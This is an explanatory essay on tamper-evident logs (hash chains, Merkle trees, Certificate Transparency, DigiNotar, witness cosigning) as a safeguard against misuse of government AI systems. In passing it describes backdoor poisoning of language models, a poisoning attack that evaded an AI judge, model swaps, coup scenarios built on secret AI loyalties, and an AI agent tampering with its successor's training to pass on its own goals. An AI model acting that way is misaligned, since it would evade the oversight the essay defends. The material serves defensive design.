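# Tamper-evident logging of administrative changes to government AI systems

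## What counts as an administrative change, and how a log can reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log is a record of events in which nobody can alter or delete an old entry without leaving a trace that others can find. Computer scientists developed the technique for business records and system security, and for more than a decade it has helped protect the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. It could also record changes to government AI systems, where a few people with administrative access can replace the model, rewrite its instructions, loosen its restrictions or give it new tasks.

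An *administrative change* is any act that alters what a deployed AI system is, what it may do or who it answers to. A *change log* records these acts, and each entry should state what changed, when, who changed it and on whose authority. Someone with the access to make such changes could use a government's AI to seize power illegally, then alter the log to hide what they did.

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, and when an order is plainly unlawful, some of those people refuse it or work slowly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, counts this reluctance among the crucial historical checks on power and argues that replacing staff with AI would remove it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) cites several South Korean commanders who refused orders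 during the constitutional crisis of 2024. An AI system in the same post acts according to its training and instructions, so whoever can change them decides how it acts.

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and Forethought expects strong pressure on governments to field systems that follow the law as well as the leader. But a model's refusals come from training, instructions and filters, and unlike a soldier's conscience, these can be rewritten by somebody with the right access, for every copy at once. Forethought tied its gravest scenarios to systems far more capable than those of April 2025, but many of those scenarios depend on administrative access, which exists in any deployed system. Such systems are already common in government offices. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several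 times a week.

### The kinds of change

Eight kinds of administrative change cover most of what an insider could do. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of change | What it alters | A government example |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The learned numbers that fix how the model responds | A tax authority replaces the model that picks returns for audit with the vendor's next version |
| Fine-tuning | The same numbers, through further training on chosen examples | An immigration office trains its case-summary model on several thousand past refusals |
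| System prompt | The standing instructions a model receives before any user's message | An administrator adds a line telling a police report-writing assistant to describe one protest group as extremist |
| Filters | Separate checks that block certain requests or answers | A defence ministry lifts the block on planning operations against its own citizens |
| Tools | The databases, programs and machines the model can operate | An interior ministry connects its office assistant to the telephone-records database |
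| User rights | Who may give the system orders, and which orders | The president's private office gains access to a system meant for career intelligence analysts |
| Routing | Which model answers which requests | One directorate's requests go to an unrestricted second model while everybody else's go to the approved one |
| Monitoring | What the system records or reports about its own use | An administrator turns off the recording of queries from a single account for a weekend |

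Agencies lawfully make several of these changes every month. Installing a new model version is routine, and there may be a good reason to connect an assistant to a sensitive database. Proper and improper changes often look the same and differ only in who authorized them and why, so a bare technical record such as "file replaced at 14:02" is of little use to an overseer.

The table also maps fairly well onto the dangers Forethought distinguishes: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access by a few people to powerful capabilities. One sentence in a system prompt about whose orders take priority could be enough to create an open loyalty. A secret loyalty would more likely come from training. Exclusive access depends on user rights, routing and filters, and requires no change to the model.

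Training is the hardest of these to judge from a record. Banerjee and Aarne report research at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge screening the training data failed to remove the poisoned samples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A change log could therefore contain a complete, truthful entry for a retraining run, including a fingerprint of the dataset, and a competent reader might still see nothing wrong. A system prompt is much easier to judge because an overseer can read it.

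### Who might misuse them

Heads of government usually order changes that someone else carries out, so a log that names only the technician omits the person who gave the order. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch must put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks, and pushes this through despite resignations and an outcry in the press. A change log would accurately record this openly made change, but the record would help only to the extent that courts and legislators could use it.

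An agency official or a military officer works closer to the AI systems and has legitimate rights over some of them. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a handful of officers with clearance for the most advanced cyber tools break into the AI advice system that most of the armed forces use. They make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This change bypasses the administrators' normal route, so a log attached only to that route would not record it.

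Insiders at the company that supplies the model are another threat. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the review of their own conduct. They also worry about junior engineers, who handle training data and weights directly and attract less notice. Forethought likewise regards leaders of AI projects as the most likely source of secret loyalties. A government customer would struggle to detect tampering by these insiders, because its own change log would show only a routine replacement of version 6 with version 7, even if the new version was compromised before delivery. The log therefore has to start at the vendor to cover changes made there.

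The last candidate is an AI agent that holds administrator credentials. It may be acting on a person's orders, in which case the log should lead back to that person. It may also be pursuing aims its developers never intended. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an agent that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. They thought the models of early 2026 probably could not do this, but expected that to change soon. An agent needs its own identity in the log, because if it works under a human administrator's name, nobody can later tell which of the two made a change.

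Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states as the most likely attackers on AI systems and insiders as moderately likely. They note that the two overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. A log aimed at insiders would also catch some of those cases.

### From an ordinary log to a chain of hashes

An ordinary log is a file to which software adds a line whenever something happens. The administrator who made a change can usually edit the file too. Keeping administrators away from the log helps, but someone has to administer the log server, and the people who might want to hide a change include some who can give that person orders. Tamper-evident logs are designed to make tampering detectable even if the person who keeps the log is dishonest.

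They rely on the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns any input, whether a sentence or the weights of a large model, into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Everything that follows is secure only if nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. If an auditor keeps a file's hash, an official cannot later produce an altered file that matches it.

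One could hash each entry separately and hand out the hashes, but the auditors' collection would grow with the log. A *hash chain* avoids this by folding each entry into a running value:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here H is the hash function, e_i is the i-th entry, h_{i-1} is the hash value after the previous entry, and the two bars mean that the data on either side is joined end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value h_0. Each later value is computed from the one before it, so the latest value depends on the whole history.

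Suppose entry 3 of an eight-entry change log records that an administrator switched off monitoring for one account, and the administrator later edits it to say that the account merely received a new password. The edit changes h_3, and because each hash is computed from the one before it, h_4 through h_8 change too. But a computer can recompute all six values in a tiny fraction of a second, producing a well-formed chain with a false third entry. The forgery fails only if someone outside the administrator's control has kept one of the original six values. Hashing therefore does not protect the record by itself, but it lets outsiders detect such an edit by keeping a single short value instead of a copy of the log.

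The chain also has a practical drawback. To show an auditor that entry 3 belongs to the log that ends in h_8, the operator has to supply all the later entries so that the auditor can compute the hashes through to h_8. This is trivial with eight entries, but with 80 million it means sending 40 million hashes for an average entry, or about 800 megabytes.

### The Merkle tree

That last calculation comes from two computer scientists at Rice University, Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), who replaced the chain with a tree. A Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and continues upward until a single value remains. For the eight-entry log it looks like this:

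```
                    root
               /            \
             P                Q
          /     \          /     \
        A        B        C        D
       / \      / \      / \      / \
      L1  L2   L3  L4   L5  L6   L7  L8
      |   |    |   |    |   |    |   |
      e1  e2   e3  e4   e5  e6   e7  e8
```

L1 is the hash of entry 1, A is H(L1 || L2), P is H(A || B), and the root is H(P || Q). Actual systems also put a 0 byte in front of every entry and a 1 byte in front of every pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies this in the technical standard for logs of web certificates.

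Suppose the administrator alters entry 3 again. This changes L3, which changes B, which changes P, which changes the root. The other eleven of the tree's fifteen hashes stay the same. An auditor who has the original root will find that the new one does not match.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator now sends the entry together with three hashes: L4, A and Q. This is the *inclusion proof*. The auditor does the rest:

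1. Hash the entry to get L3.
2. Combine L3 with L4 to get B.
3. Combine A with B to get P.
4. Combine P with Q and compare the result with the root already on file.

If the result matches, entry 3 stands in the log exactly as shown. An operator who had changed the entry would need to find different hashes that still led to the old root, which the hash function makes infeasible. The auditor has learned nothing readable about the other seven entries, and this matters for a government log full of classified material. An agency could even publish the root to the world while keeping every entry secret. The root is then a *commitment*, a value that fixes the record now and allows a check later. (Each entry should include some random data, or an outsider could guess a short entry and test the guess.)

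Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes, a million need 20, and 80 million need 27. Twenty-seven SHA-256 hashes take up 864 bytes. The complete proof in Crosby and Wallach's prototype was about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for the chain. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of this type for AI agents' actions and measured proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes.

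This kind of logging is also fast. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's program added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. A government AI system might see some dozens of administrative changes in a busy week, so limited computing power is not what keeps agencies from logging them this way.

### What a consistency proof adds

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the tree with a particular root, and the operator issues the roots. An operator could delete entry 3, rebuild the tree from the remaining seven entries, publish the new root and give valid inclusion proofs for all seven. A *consistency proof* guards against this by showing that a newer log contains an older one unchanged.

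Suppose a parliamentary auditor wrote down the root when the log had six entries. The tree's right-hand side then held only entries 5 and 6, so the root was H(P || C). The log has since grown to eight entries, and its root is now H(P || Q), where Q is H(C || D). The operator sends the auditor P, C and D. The auditor computes the old root from P and C and checks it against the one written down, then computes Q from C and D, and the new root from P and Q. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same in both versions of the log.

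Suppose the operator altered entry 3 in between. The new root is then computed from a different value, P′, in place of P. P gives only the old root and P′ gives only the new one, so no list of hashes will satisfy both checks. These proofs also stay short, with at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries under the bound that Laurie and colleagues give. They acknowledge that their tree is essentially Crosby and Wallach's, with a different treatment of trees that are not full.

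Detecting tampering depends on someone other than the operator holding an old root. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing." If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a given root, the operator can falsify the entries under it. In their design, the log's users pass each new root to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor is assumed to be incorruptible. The auditors must also compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator can show different versions of the log to different people, which is called a *split view*. The usual remedy is to have independent *witnesses* check and co-sign every root.

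Earlier designs assumed that the log's operator is honest until some moment of failure and dishonest afterwards, so they protect only the entries made before that moment. Crosby and Wallach treat the operator as untrusted from the start. This suits government AI systems much better, since a usurper may well control the log server before making the first improper change.

They also allow auditors to check only a random sample of roots to save effort, on the grounds that an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. This reasoning is weak against a coup, where a single falsified entry in a decisive week might be enough. But a change log is small enough for auditors to check every root.

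### Four questions to ask of any log

The mathematics settles less than it may seem to. Four things have to go right before a change log can expose anyone, and they fail independently of each other:

- Did the change enter the log?
- Can anyone rewrite the record?
- Does anyone read it?
- Can the reader act?

A hash tree can reveal whether logged entries were later rewritten, as long as its old roots are in safe hands. **It can't reveal whether every change was logged in the first place.** If an administrator edited the system prompt directly on the server between entries 5 and 6, by a route that writes nothing to the log, the tree would still hold eight genuine entries and every inclusion and consistency proof would work, but the log would have no record of the edit.

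Crosby and Wallach's guarantees do not include *completeness*, the property that every change to the system appears in the log. They mention insiders who may want to perform "unlogged activities", but their guarantees begin only once an event has been correctly inserted, and they trust the log's users to insert events honestly. This is a serious limitation for administrative changes, because the person submitting the entry is also the person under suspicion.

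Zhang lists completeness as a requirement separate from the append-only property and tries to secure it through the architecture. An AI agent can act only through a small trusted program that also writes the log, so an action should not be able to happen without being logged. This works well against agents without special privileges. Zhang concedes that somebody with full control of the machine could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. An administrator has that control. Zhang suggests defending against this with special hardware that can sign a statement of what software it is running (*attestation*) and with copies of the root kept elsewhere. Attestation makes unlogged changes harder, while the copies expose rewriting but do not improve completeness.

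Reading a log's entries is a separate job from checking its proofs, though people confuse the two. *Transparency Logs*, an article from transparency.dev, a project that publishes open-source software for such logs, sorts the possible checks into two groups. The first covers whether the operator is behaving: whether an entry is present, whether the log has only grown, and whether everybody sees the same version. The second covers whether the entries themselves are evidence of wrongdoing. "Lies can also be recorded in logs," the article says, and it compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras that nobody is watching, where the footage may help to reconstruct a theft only after the thief has left.

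Who can do this reading depends on what an entry claims. Another guide from the same project, transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*, recommends asking who makes a claim, who acts on it and who can verify it. Only the owner of a domain knows whether a web certificate for it was properly issued. An entry in a government change log makes a similar claim, roughly "the deputy minister approved this new prompt for this purpose". A software engineer can confirm that the prompt changed, but perhaps only the deputy minister and whoever holds the paper file know whether the deputy minister approved it. So a change log needs readers inside the institution as well as outside, and officials should receive a copy of the entries that name them.

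According to transparency.dev, an ordinary transparency log offers no way to prove that a search has returned every matching entry, so it advises readers to download the whole log. Crosby and Wallach partly solve this by flagging important entries and hashing the flags into the tree, which lets the operator prove that a list of flagged entries is complete. An oversight committee could then ask for every entry where monitoring was turned off and know that the operator had left none out, provided that someone had flagged those entries correctly when they were added.

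Tamper-evident logging provides no means of acting on what a log reveals. Laurie and colleagues say that what people do after finding a wrongly issued web certificate is beyond the scope of their document, and point to existing remedies such as having the certificate revoked. The companies that run those remedies have strong reasons to use them. Someone who finds evidence of a coup in a change log needs the help of a court, legislature, newspaper or military commander that is still independent, and needs it before the new rulers are secure. An accurate record that surfaces after that can still support a prosecution, but only if someone remains who can bring one.

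### What Forethought recommends

Forethought's coup report discusses logging mostly as a record of how people *use* AI systems. It recommends that AI developers log activity and review it afterwards, in addition to training models to refuse and monitoring them live. It argues for later review because much preparation for a coup looks harmless in any single session. Lobbying is legal, for example, and looking for security holes is the first step in fixing them. A pattern may appear only over many sessions, and only to a reviewer who can compare what the user did with what their job requires. When a powerful capability is not shared with outside parties, the report recommends sending logs and transcripts of its use to several trusted actors.

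Its proposals on changes to the model are fewer but more relevant here. It recommends that staff reach versions without safety guardrails only through an interface that logs and monitors their use, or with the permission of several people, and that more than one person review all code used in developing a model. It also recommends that the developer take a fingerprint of the model immediately after training, for instance by hashing the weights, save it "in multiple safe places" and check regularly that it still matches. Banerjee and Aarne, who write about national security, are concerned about the *model swap*, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. They consider a similar measure, checksums of the weights with signatures at each stage of development, the most promising defence.

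The fingerprint is easy to compute, and keeping it in several safe places protects it because an insider would have to corrupt all of them. However, it detects only some of the changes in the table. A new system prompt, a removed filter or a changed routing rule does not alter the weights, so the fingerprint still matches. A model with a secret loyalty trained into it from the start also matches its own fingerprint, which is why Forethought wants separate audits for hidden loyalties. Legitimate updates change the fingerprint too, so a mismatch is meaningful only if there is a list of authorised versions to compare it with. For a system that changes every few weeks, that list amounts to a change log and would need the same protection as any other.

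Forethought admits the main objection, that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of the safeguards. It replies that removing them would not always be easy. The government cannot cancel some measures alone, such as terms in a supplier's contract, and others are harder to justify scrapping if they have been cheap to run. Many would-be usurpers may also be opportunists who would act only if they saw an easy opening, though no one knows how many coups would start that way and the report offers no evidence. If outside parties expect a new root from the change log every day, a leader cannot have the log switched off unnoticed, because no root would arrive the next day.

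## Web certificates: public logs after the DigiNotar break-in

The largest test of public tamper-evident logs so far has been on the web, and it began with a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose own logs failed.

When a browser connects to google.com, the server sends it a certificate, a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to that name. The browser accepts the certificate if it comes from a *certificate authority* it trusts, a company or agency that is supposed to check who controls a name before it signs. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out that browsers trust dozens of these authorities directly and hundreds more indirectly, and that any of them can issue a certificate for any website. An attacker who controls the weakest authority and can intercept a user's traffic can therefore pose as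 Google.

### The break-in and the missing records

DigiNotar sold certificates to businesses and to the Dutch state. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the security company Fox-IT. The intruder got into DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011 and by 1 July had reached the protected part of the network, where eight servers managed the certificates. The intruder gained full administrative rights on all eight. The first fraudulent certificate, covering every Google address, dates from 10 July. By 20 July there were at least 531, for names including Skype, Facebook, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and Mossad.

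DigiNotar kept the signing keys in a separate hardware device, and an employee had to activate a key with a smartcard before it could be used. Some keys were left active around the clock so that the servers could sign routine lists automatically, and the intruder could use those keys. DigiNotar had no record of when the cards had been in the device. Investigators could rule out abuse for only one authority, whose card had reportedly stayed in a vault.

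DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. On the server for government certificates, someone (presumably the intruder) switched logging off at 02:13 on 2 July, and it stayed off for eight hours. Another server issued 198 fraudulent certificates in one evening, and its log has no entries from a few hours later until the next morning. The intruder had also deleted database records. The serial number of the certificate later used against Iranian Gmail users survived only in a deleted file that the investigators recovered. For 198 of the 531 certificates, the investigators had a log entry but no certificate. Those entries did not include the serial numbers that DigiNotar needed to revoke the certificates.

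The software provided simple tamper-evidence by signing blocks of its own log files. Two files failed the signature check and the rest passed. But Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not establish whether the software would detect a missing file, and they described a way around the signatures. An intruder could back up the databases and logs, issue certificates, and then restore the backup, which would remove all the evidence. The restored files would be genuine, so their signatures would be valid. An outside auditor holding a root computed after the backup would have caught this, because the restored log would be shorter than the one the root summarised. DigiNotar had no such auditor, so the investigators could draw only tentative conclusions from suspicious entries and could not conclude anything from their absence.

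### Seven weeks to discovery

DigiNotar had a simple completeness check, an automatic daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with the paperwork kept separately in its back office. The test had been out of order, and when it started working again on 19 July it reported certificates with no paperwork. The company revoked the certificates it could find and hired an outside security firm. By the end of July it believed that it had contained the incident, but it had missed the Google certificate.

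From 4 August the attacker used that certificate to intercept Iranian users' connections to Google on a large scale. Many browsers check with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times, to about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. It returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise, as the standards of the time prescribed. DigiNotar therefore had a log of the attack for more than three weeks, but apparently no one acted on it.

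An Iranian Gmail user raised the alarm on 28 August by posting a browser warning on a Google support forum. Google's Chrome browser showed the warning because it had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's own sites, a precaution that browser makers could not extend to the whole web. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which alerted DigiNotar. The company revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August. The serial number was not in its management software, so staff had to create a second certificate with the same number and revoke that one. The public had learned of the fraud 49 days after the first fraudulent certificate was issued and 40 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in.

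### A government that depended on the certificates

DigiNotar's certificates also protected Dutch government services, including tax returns and DigiD, the login citizens use to identify themselves. DigiNotar at first claimed that government sites were not at risk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. But on 2 September Fox-IT reported that the intruder had also reached the government's certificate server. Nico van Eijk, a professor of information law, recalled in Computers & Law (2013) that the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, read out a statement in an extra Dutch television news broadcast at one in the morning.

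That night the cabinet withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over running its systems. Three days later two ministers informed the lower house of parliament by letter that DigiNotar had never reported the break-in to the government (Tweede Kamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2011). Donner told the Tweede Kamer that 2% uncertainty had been enough to treat the certificates as 100% unreliable.

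Tens of thousands of DigiNotar certificates were in doubt. Government computers used many of them to recognise each other, and the ministers feared serious disruption if they all stopped working at once. Microsoft was about to release an update that would make Windows reject everything from DigiNotar. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) announced that the company would delay the update in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's explicit request. Most Dutch computers therefore went on accepting certificates that the government had just declared unreliable. Even with the extra week, some municipalities had trouble with their online services, the bar association went back to sending the courts paper documents, and new on-board computers for taxis fell about six months behind schedule, according to the ministers' next letter to the Tweede Kamer.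 Van Eijk also criticised the lack of a legal basis for the takeover and for the negotiations with Microsoft.

An agency that found an improper change in an AI system it used every day would face a similar choice between running a system it no longer trusted and stopping work. A change log would help with that choice only if the agency had also kept an earlier version of the system it could restore.

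### How Certificate Transparency works

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, name the DigiNotar hack as the event that led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates. These logs do not stop an authority from issuing a wrongful certificate, but they let the owner of the name find out about it. The process has six steps:

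1. The certificate authority submits the contents of a new certificate to several public logs, which independent organisations run.
2. Each log checks that the submission comes from a recognised authority and returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is in effect a receipt and a promise to add the certificate.
3. The authority attaches the receipts to the finished certificate.
4. Each log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*, and publishes a new signed root.
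5. A browser that receives the certificate looks for the receipts and refuses the connection if they are missing.
6. Monitors read the logs and alert the owners of the names. An owner who does not recognise a certificate can demand that the authority revoke it.

The maximum merge delay, which has typically been 24 hours, lets a busy log issue receipts at once and update its tree later. During that time a fraudulent certificate already works, but monitors can't see it yet. If the log never adds the certificate, anyone who has the receipt has signed proof that the log broke its promise. Some newer logs close the gap by adding the entry before issuing the receipt. A government change log should do the same, because a day's delay could hide changes for much of a coup.

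If this system had been in place in 2011, the attacker would have had to submit the false Google certificate to public logs before browsers accepted it. Google could then have found it in about a day. To avoid logging the certificate, the attacker would also have had to steal the keys of two logs, which would have been much harder than breaking into DigiNotar alone.

### Why issuers log at all

Neither an authority that has issued a certificate by mistake nor an intruder wants to publish it, but the fifth step forces them to. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an incident report from a network company that runs some of the logs, explains that many modern browsers reject a certificate without receipts from at least two logs. An unlogged certificate is therefore nearly useless for deceiving web users. The DigiNotar intruder could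 switch off logging because the certificates worked just as well without it.

Where logging or signing is voluntary, few people do it. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, are signed, although publishers have the option to sign what they upload. The Python language's package library also offered optional signatures, but few people used them and it eventually withdrew support. Maven Central, a library for Java software, instead refuses packages without a signature.

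Google introduced the rule for certificates in stages. Chrome began in January 2015 with "extended validation" certificates, a more expensive class, and since April 2018 has applied the rule to all new ones. Apple followed later that year and Mozilla's Firefox in 2025. The rule works because a handful of browser makers control what nearly everybody's software will accept, and they are not the ones issuing most of the certificates. A government that runs its own AI on its own machines has no such outsider unless somebody builds one in. (Apple has tried this with AI servers, as a later section describes.)

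### Split views and the limits of gossip

In the fifth step, the browser checks receipts and need not check the log itself. Syta and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by stealing the keys of one certificate authority and two logs, or by coercing their owners into signing. The attacker signs a false certificate and two false receipts, shows them to one victim, and never adds the certificate to the public tree. If the victim's browser asked for an inclusion proof, the attacker could create a split view by building a second tree for that victim alone. Every proof within that tree would be valid.

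The first remedy was *gossip*, in which browsers, websites and auditors tell each other which roots they have seen. If the same log has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that its operator, or someone with the operator's keys, has cheated. But gossip detects cheating only after the fact, when the false website may already have installed software on the victim's computer that disables the check. An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can also block the messages, perhaps for good if the victim never connects from anywhere else. A browser that passes on its receipts also reveals which sites its user has visited. The internet's standards body drafted a gossip protocol but never finished it.

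### Witnesses who sign first

Syta and colleagues proposed that independent witnesses sign each new root before anyone relies on it, and that users' software reject any root with too few signatures. The software can check the signatures without contacting anyone, so controlling the victim's connection no longer helps an attacker. The attacker has to control many witnesses or show them the false root, and an honest witness will refuse to sign a root that contradicts the history it has already signed. The witnesses keep the log consistent but leave monitors to judge the certificates in it.

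How many signatures users should require depends on how many witnesses might be corrupt. Suppose a log has seven witnesses and users require four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least one witness. If that witness is corrupt, it can sign two conflicting versions of the log, while three honest witnesses see only the first and the other three see only the second. If users require five signatures, any two groups share at least three witnesses, so the operator needs three corrupt ones. In general, a log with 3f + 1 witnesses can withstand f corrupt ones if users require 2f + 1 signatures. Syta and colleagues calculate that with more than 3,000 witnesses, a conspiracy of 1,000 could not create a split view.

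Thousands of separate signatures would be slow to collect and check. Their protocol, CoSi, merges them into one. Each witness has a secret number x_i and a public key X_i = G^(x_i), where G is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from X_i to x_i. The witnesses form a tree with the log's operator at the top, and each one communicates only with its neighbours above and below. To sign a root S:

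1. The operator sends S down the tree.
2. Each witness picks a new random number v_i and sends up V_i = G^(v_i), and the values are multiplied together on the way, giving V.
3. The operator computes c = H(V || S) and sends it down.
4. Each witness that accepts S sends up r_i = v_i − c·x_i, and the tree adds these numbers into a single sum r.

The signature is the pair (c, r). To check it, a user multiplies the witnesses' public keys into one key X, computes G^r · X^c, and hashes the result with S. The secret numbers cancel out, so G^r · X^c equals V and the hash equals c. If any response is wrong, the check fails. The signature takes about 100 bytes, plus a list of any offline witnesses, whose keys the user leaves out of X.

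Syta and colleagues tested this with up to 33,825 witness programs on 32 machines, adding a 200-millisecond delay to each round trip to imitate a worldwide network. With 8,192 witnesses, a round of signing took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Collecting individual signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and an older method based on shared secrets became impractical beyond about 32. Adding CoSi to Google's certificate log software required a 315-line change.

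These results settle the question of speed, but one team ran all the witnesses, so the test could not show whether thousands of independent organisations would take part or resist pressure. For a government change log, resistance to pressure matters far more than speed, since twenty witnesses could simply sign one by one. CoSi was designed with coercion in mind, such as a government forcing a software vendor to sign a doctored update for particular users. A government that is itself under suspicion can put pressure on domestic witnesses just as it can on the log's operator, so some witnesses would have to be abroad or in institutions that the executive cannot easily command. Secrecy need not prevent this, since witnesses see only hashes.

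Witness networks exist in 2026, but they are far smaller than the one in the CoSi experiment. Sigsum, a public log for software signatures, was designed around witnesses, and developers of several logs have worked on a common protocol so that one witness can serve many logs. No major browser is known to require witness signatures for certificate logs, and in February 2026 Zhang still described Certificate Transparency as relying on outside gossip to catch split views.

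### What the logs have caught

| Case | First wrongful certificate | Public discovery | Delay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 10 July 2011 | 28 August 2011 | 49 days | Chrome's built-in list of Google's keys |
| Symantec, for google.com | 14 September 2015 | 18 September 2015 | 4 days | Public logs, read by Google |
| Fina, for 1.1.1.1 | 18 February 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 561 days | Public logs, read by outsiders |

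Thawte, a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities in the world, produced a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome had required issuers to log extended-validation certificates like this one since January of that year, so it appeared in the public logs and Google noticed it. Symantec explained that the certificate came from an internal test, dismissed the employees involved and reported 23 such test certificates. Google's engineers found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, for 76 domain names, plus 2,458 for names that nobody had registered.

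Google responded by demanding that Symantec log every new certificate from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improperly issued certificates in the logs, some from July 2016. Chrome then phased out its trust in Symantec's existing certificates and had stopped accepting them by October 2018. Certificate Transparency worked well here because outsiders could correct Symantec's incomplete account of its mistakes without its cooperation, and one of them, Google, had the power to put it out of the certificate business.

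### Twelve entries that nobody noticed

The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Someone who impersonated the service could see which sites people visit and send them to false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, Croatia's Financial Agency, issued twelve certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were issued during internal tests because someone had entered the wrong address. It revoked several within minutes, which suggests routine clean-up after testing, but one from May 2025 remained valid for more than three months. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

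All twelve certificates were in the public logs. A post on the discussion site Hacker News drew attention to them on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare's channel for security problems received two reports, but staff misjudged them and neither led to a response. On 3 September, Youfu Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) listed the certificates on a Mozilla mailing list, and Cloudflare's engineers responded. Microsoft, whose Windows system trusted Fina, blocked the certificates that evening. Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning, less than 20 hours after the mailing-list post.

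Cloudflare was better placed than almost any other organisation to notice such certificates, because it runs certificate logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about them. It admitted to three failures. Its alerts covered certificates for names but not for numerical addresses. It had not built good enough filters to separate suspicious certificates from the huge number it legitimately obtains. And because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its own domains.

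Cloudflare also considered the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not, so the certificates would have worked with any such software that trusted Fina even if Fina had not logged them. Fina even treated publication as part of the mishap, saying that because of the error the certificates "were published on Certificate Transparency log servers." Cloudflare could check the logs for other wrongful certificates, but because certificates can work without being logged, it could not know whether unlogged ones existed.

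A log that nobody has been reading can still help after an incident. Cloudflare had a list of nine certificates fifteen minutes after it declared an incident, and it soon had all twelve. Fox-IT had copied the disks of 265 DigiNotar systems and still could not determine how many fraudulent certificates there were. Once someone looked at Cloudflare's certificates in the log, the clean-up was quick and fairly reliable. But the log had protected nobody for the eighteen months before that, and it probably could not have deterred anyone who knew that Cloudflare wasn't watching.

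A government change log would have far fewer entries, so noise should be less of a problem. The blind spot over numerical addresses is more worrying, because a committee that set up alerts for new models and new system prompts could just as easily overlook routing changes. The committee could test for this by having someone add a harmless entry of each kind, unannounced, and seeing whether anyone asks about it.

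## Two state-level cases: the Greek wiretaps and Estonia's hash-linked logs

Adding a harmless entry to a log can show whether anyone reads it, but not whether real changes are recorded. In August 2004 intruders altered the software of Greece's largest mobile network so that it copied senior officials' calls without logging it. Estonia has spent nearly two decades building state records that nobody can secretly rewrite. Yet in 2025 it emerged that officials had been obtaining bank statements through a channel that account holders could not inspect.

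### Taps without warrants

In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the Greek case from hundreds of pages of testimony to a parliamentary committee. The intruders tapped Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and Greece's EU commissioner. They also tapped naval staff, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the total at 106 customers of Vodafone Greece.

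Police in most countries tap a phone by taking a warrant to the phone company, so telephone exchanges have a built-in function that copies a call to a second line. In the Ericsson exchanges that Vodafone used, one program copied the calls and kept a list of taps. Another program, sold separately, managed the requests and kept a list of those. An auditor who found a tap with no matching request would have had good reason to suspect abuse. Vodafone had not bought the management program, but an upgrade in early 2003 had installed the copying program, so its exchanges could tap phones but had no list of authorised taps to check the actual taps against.

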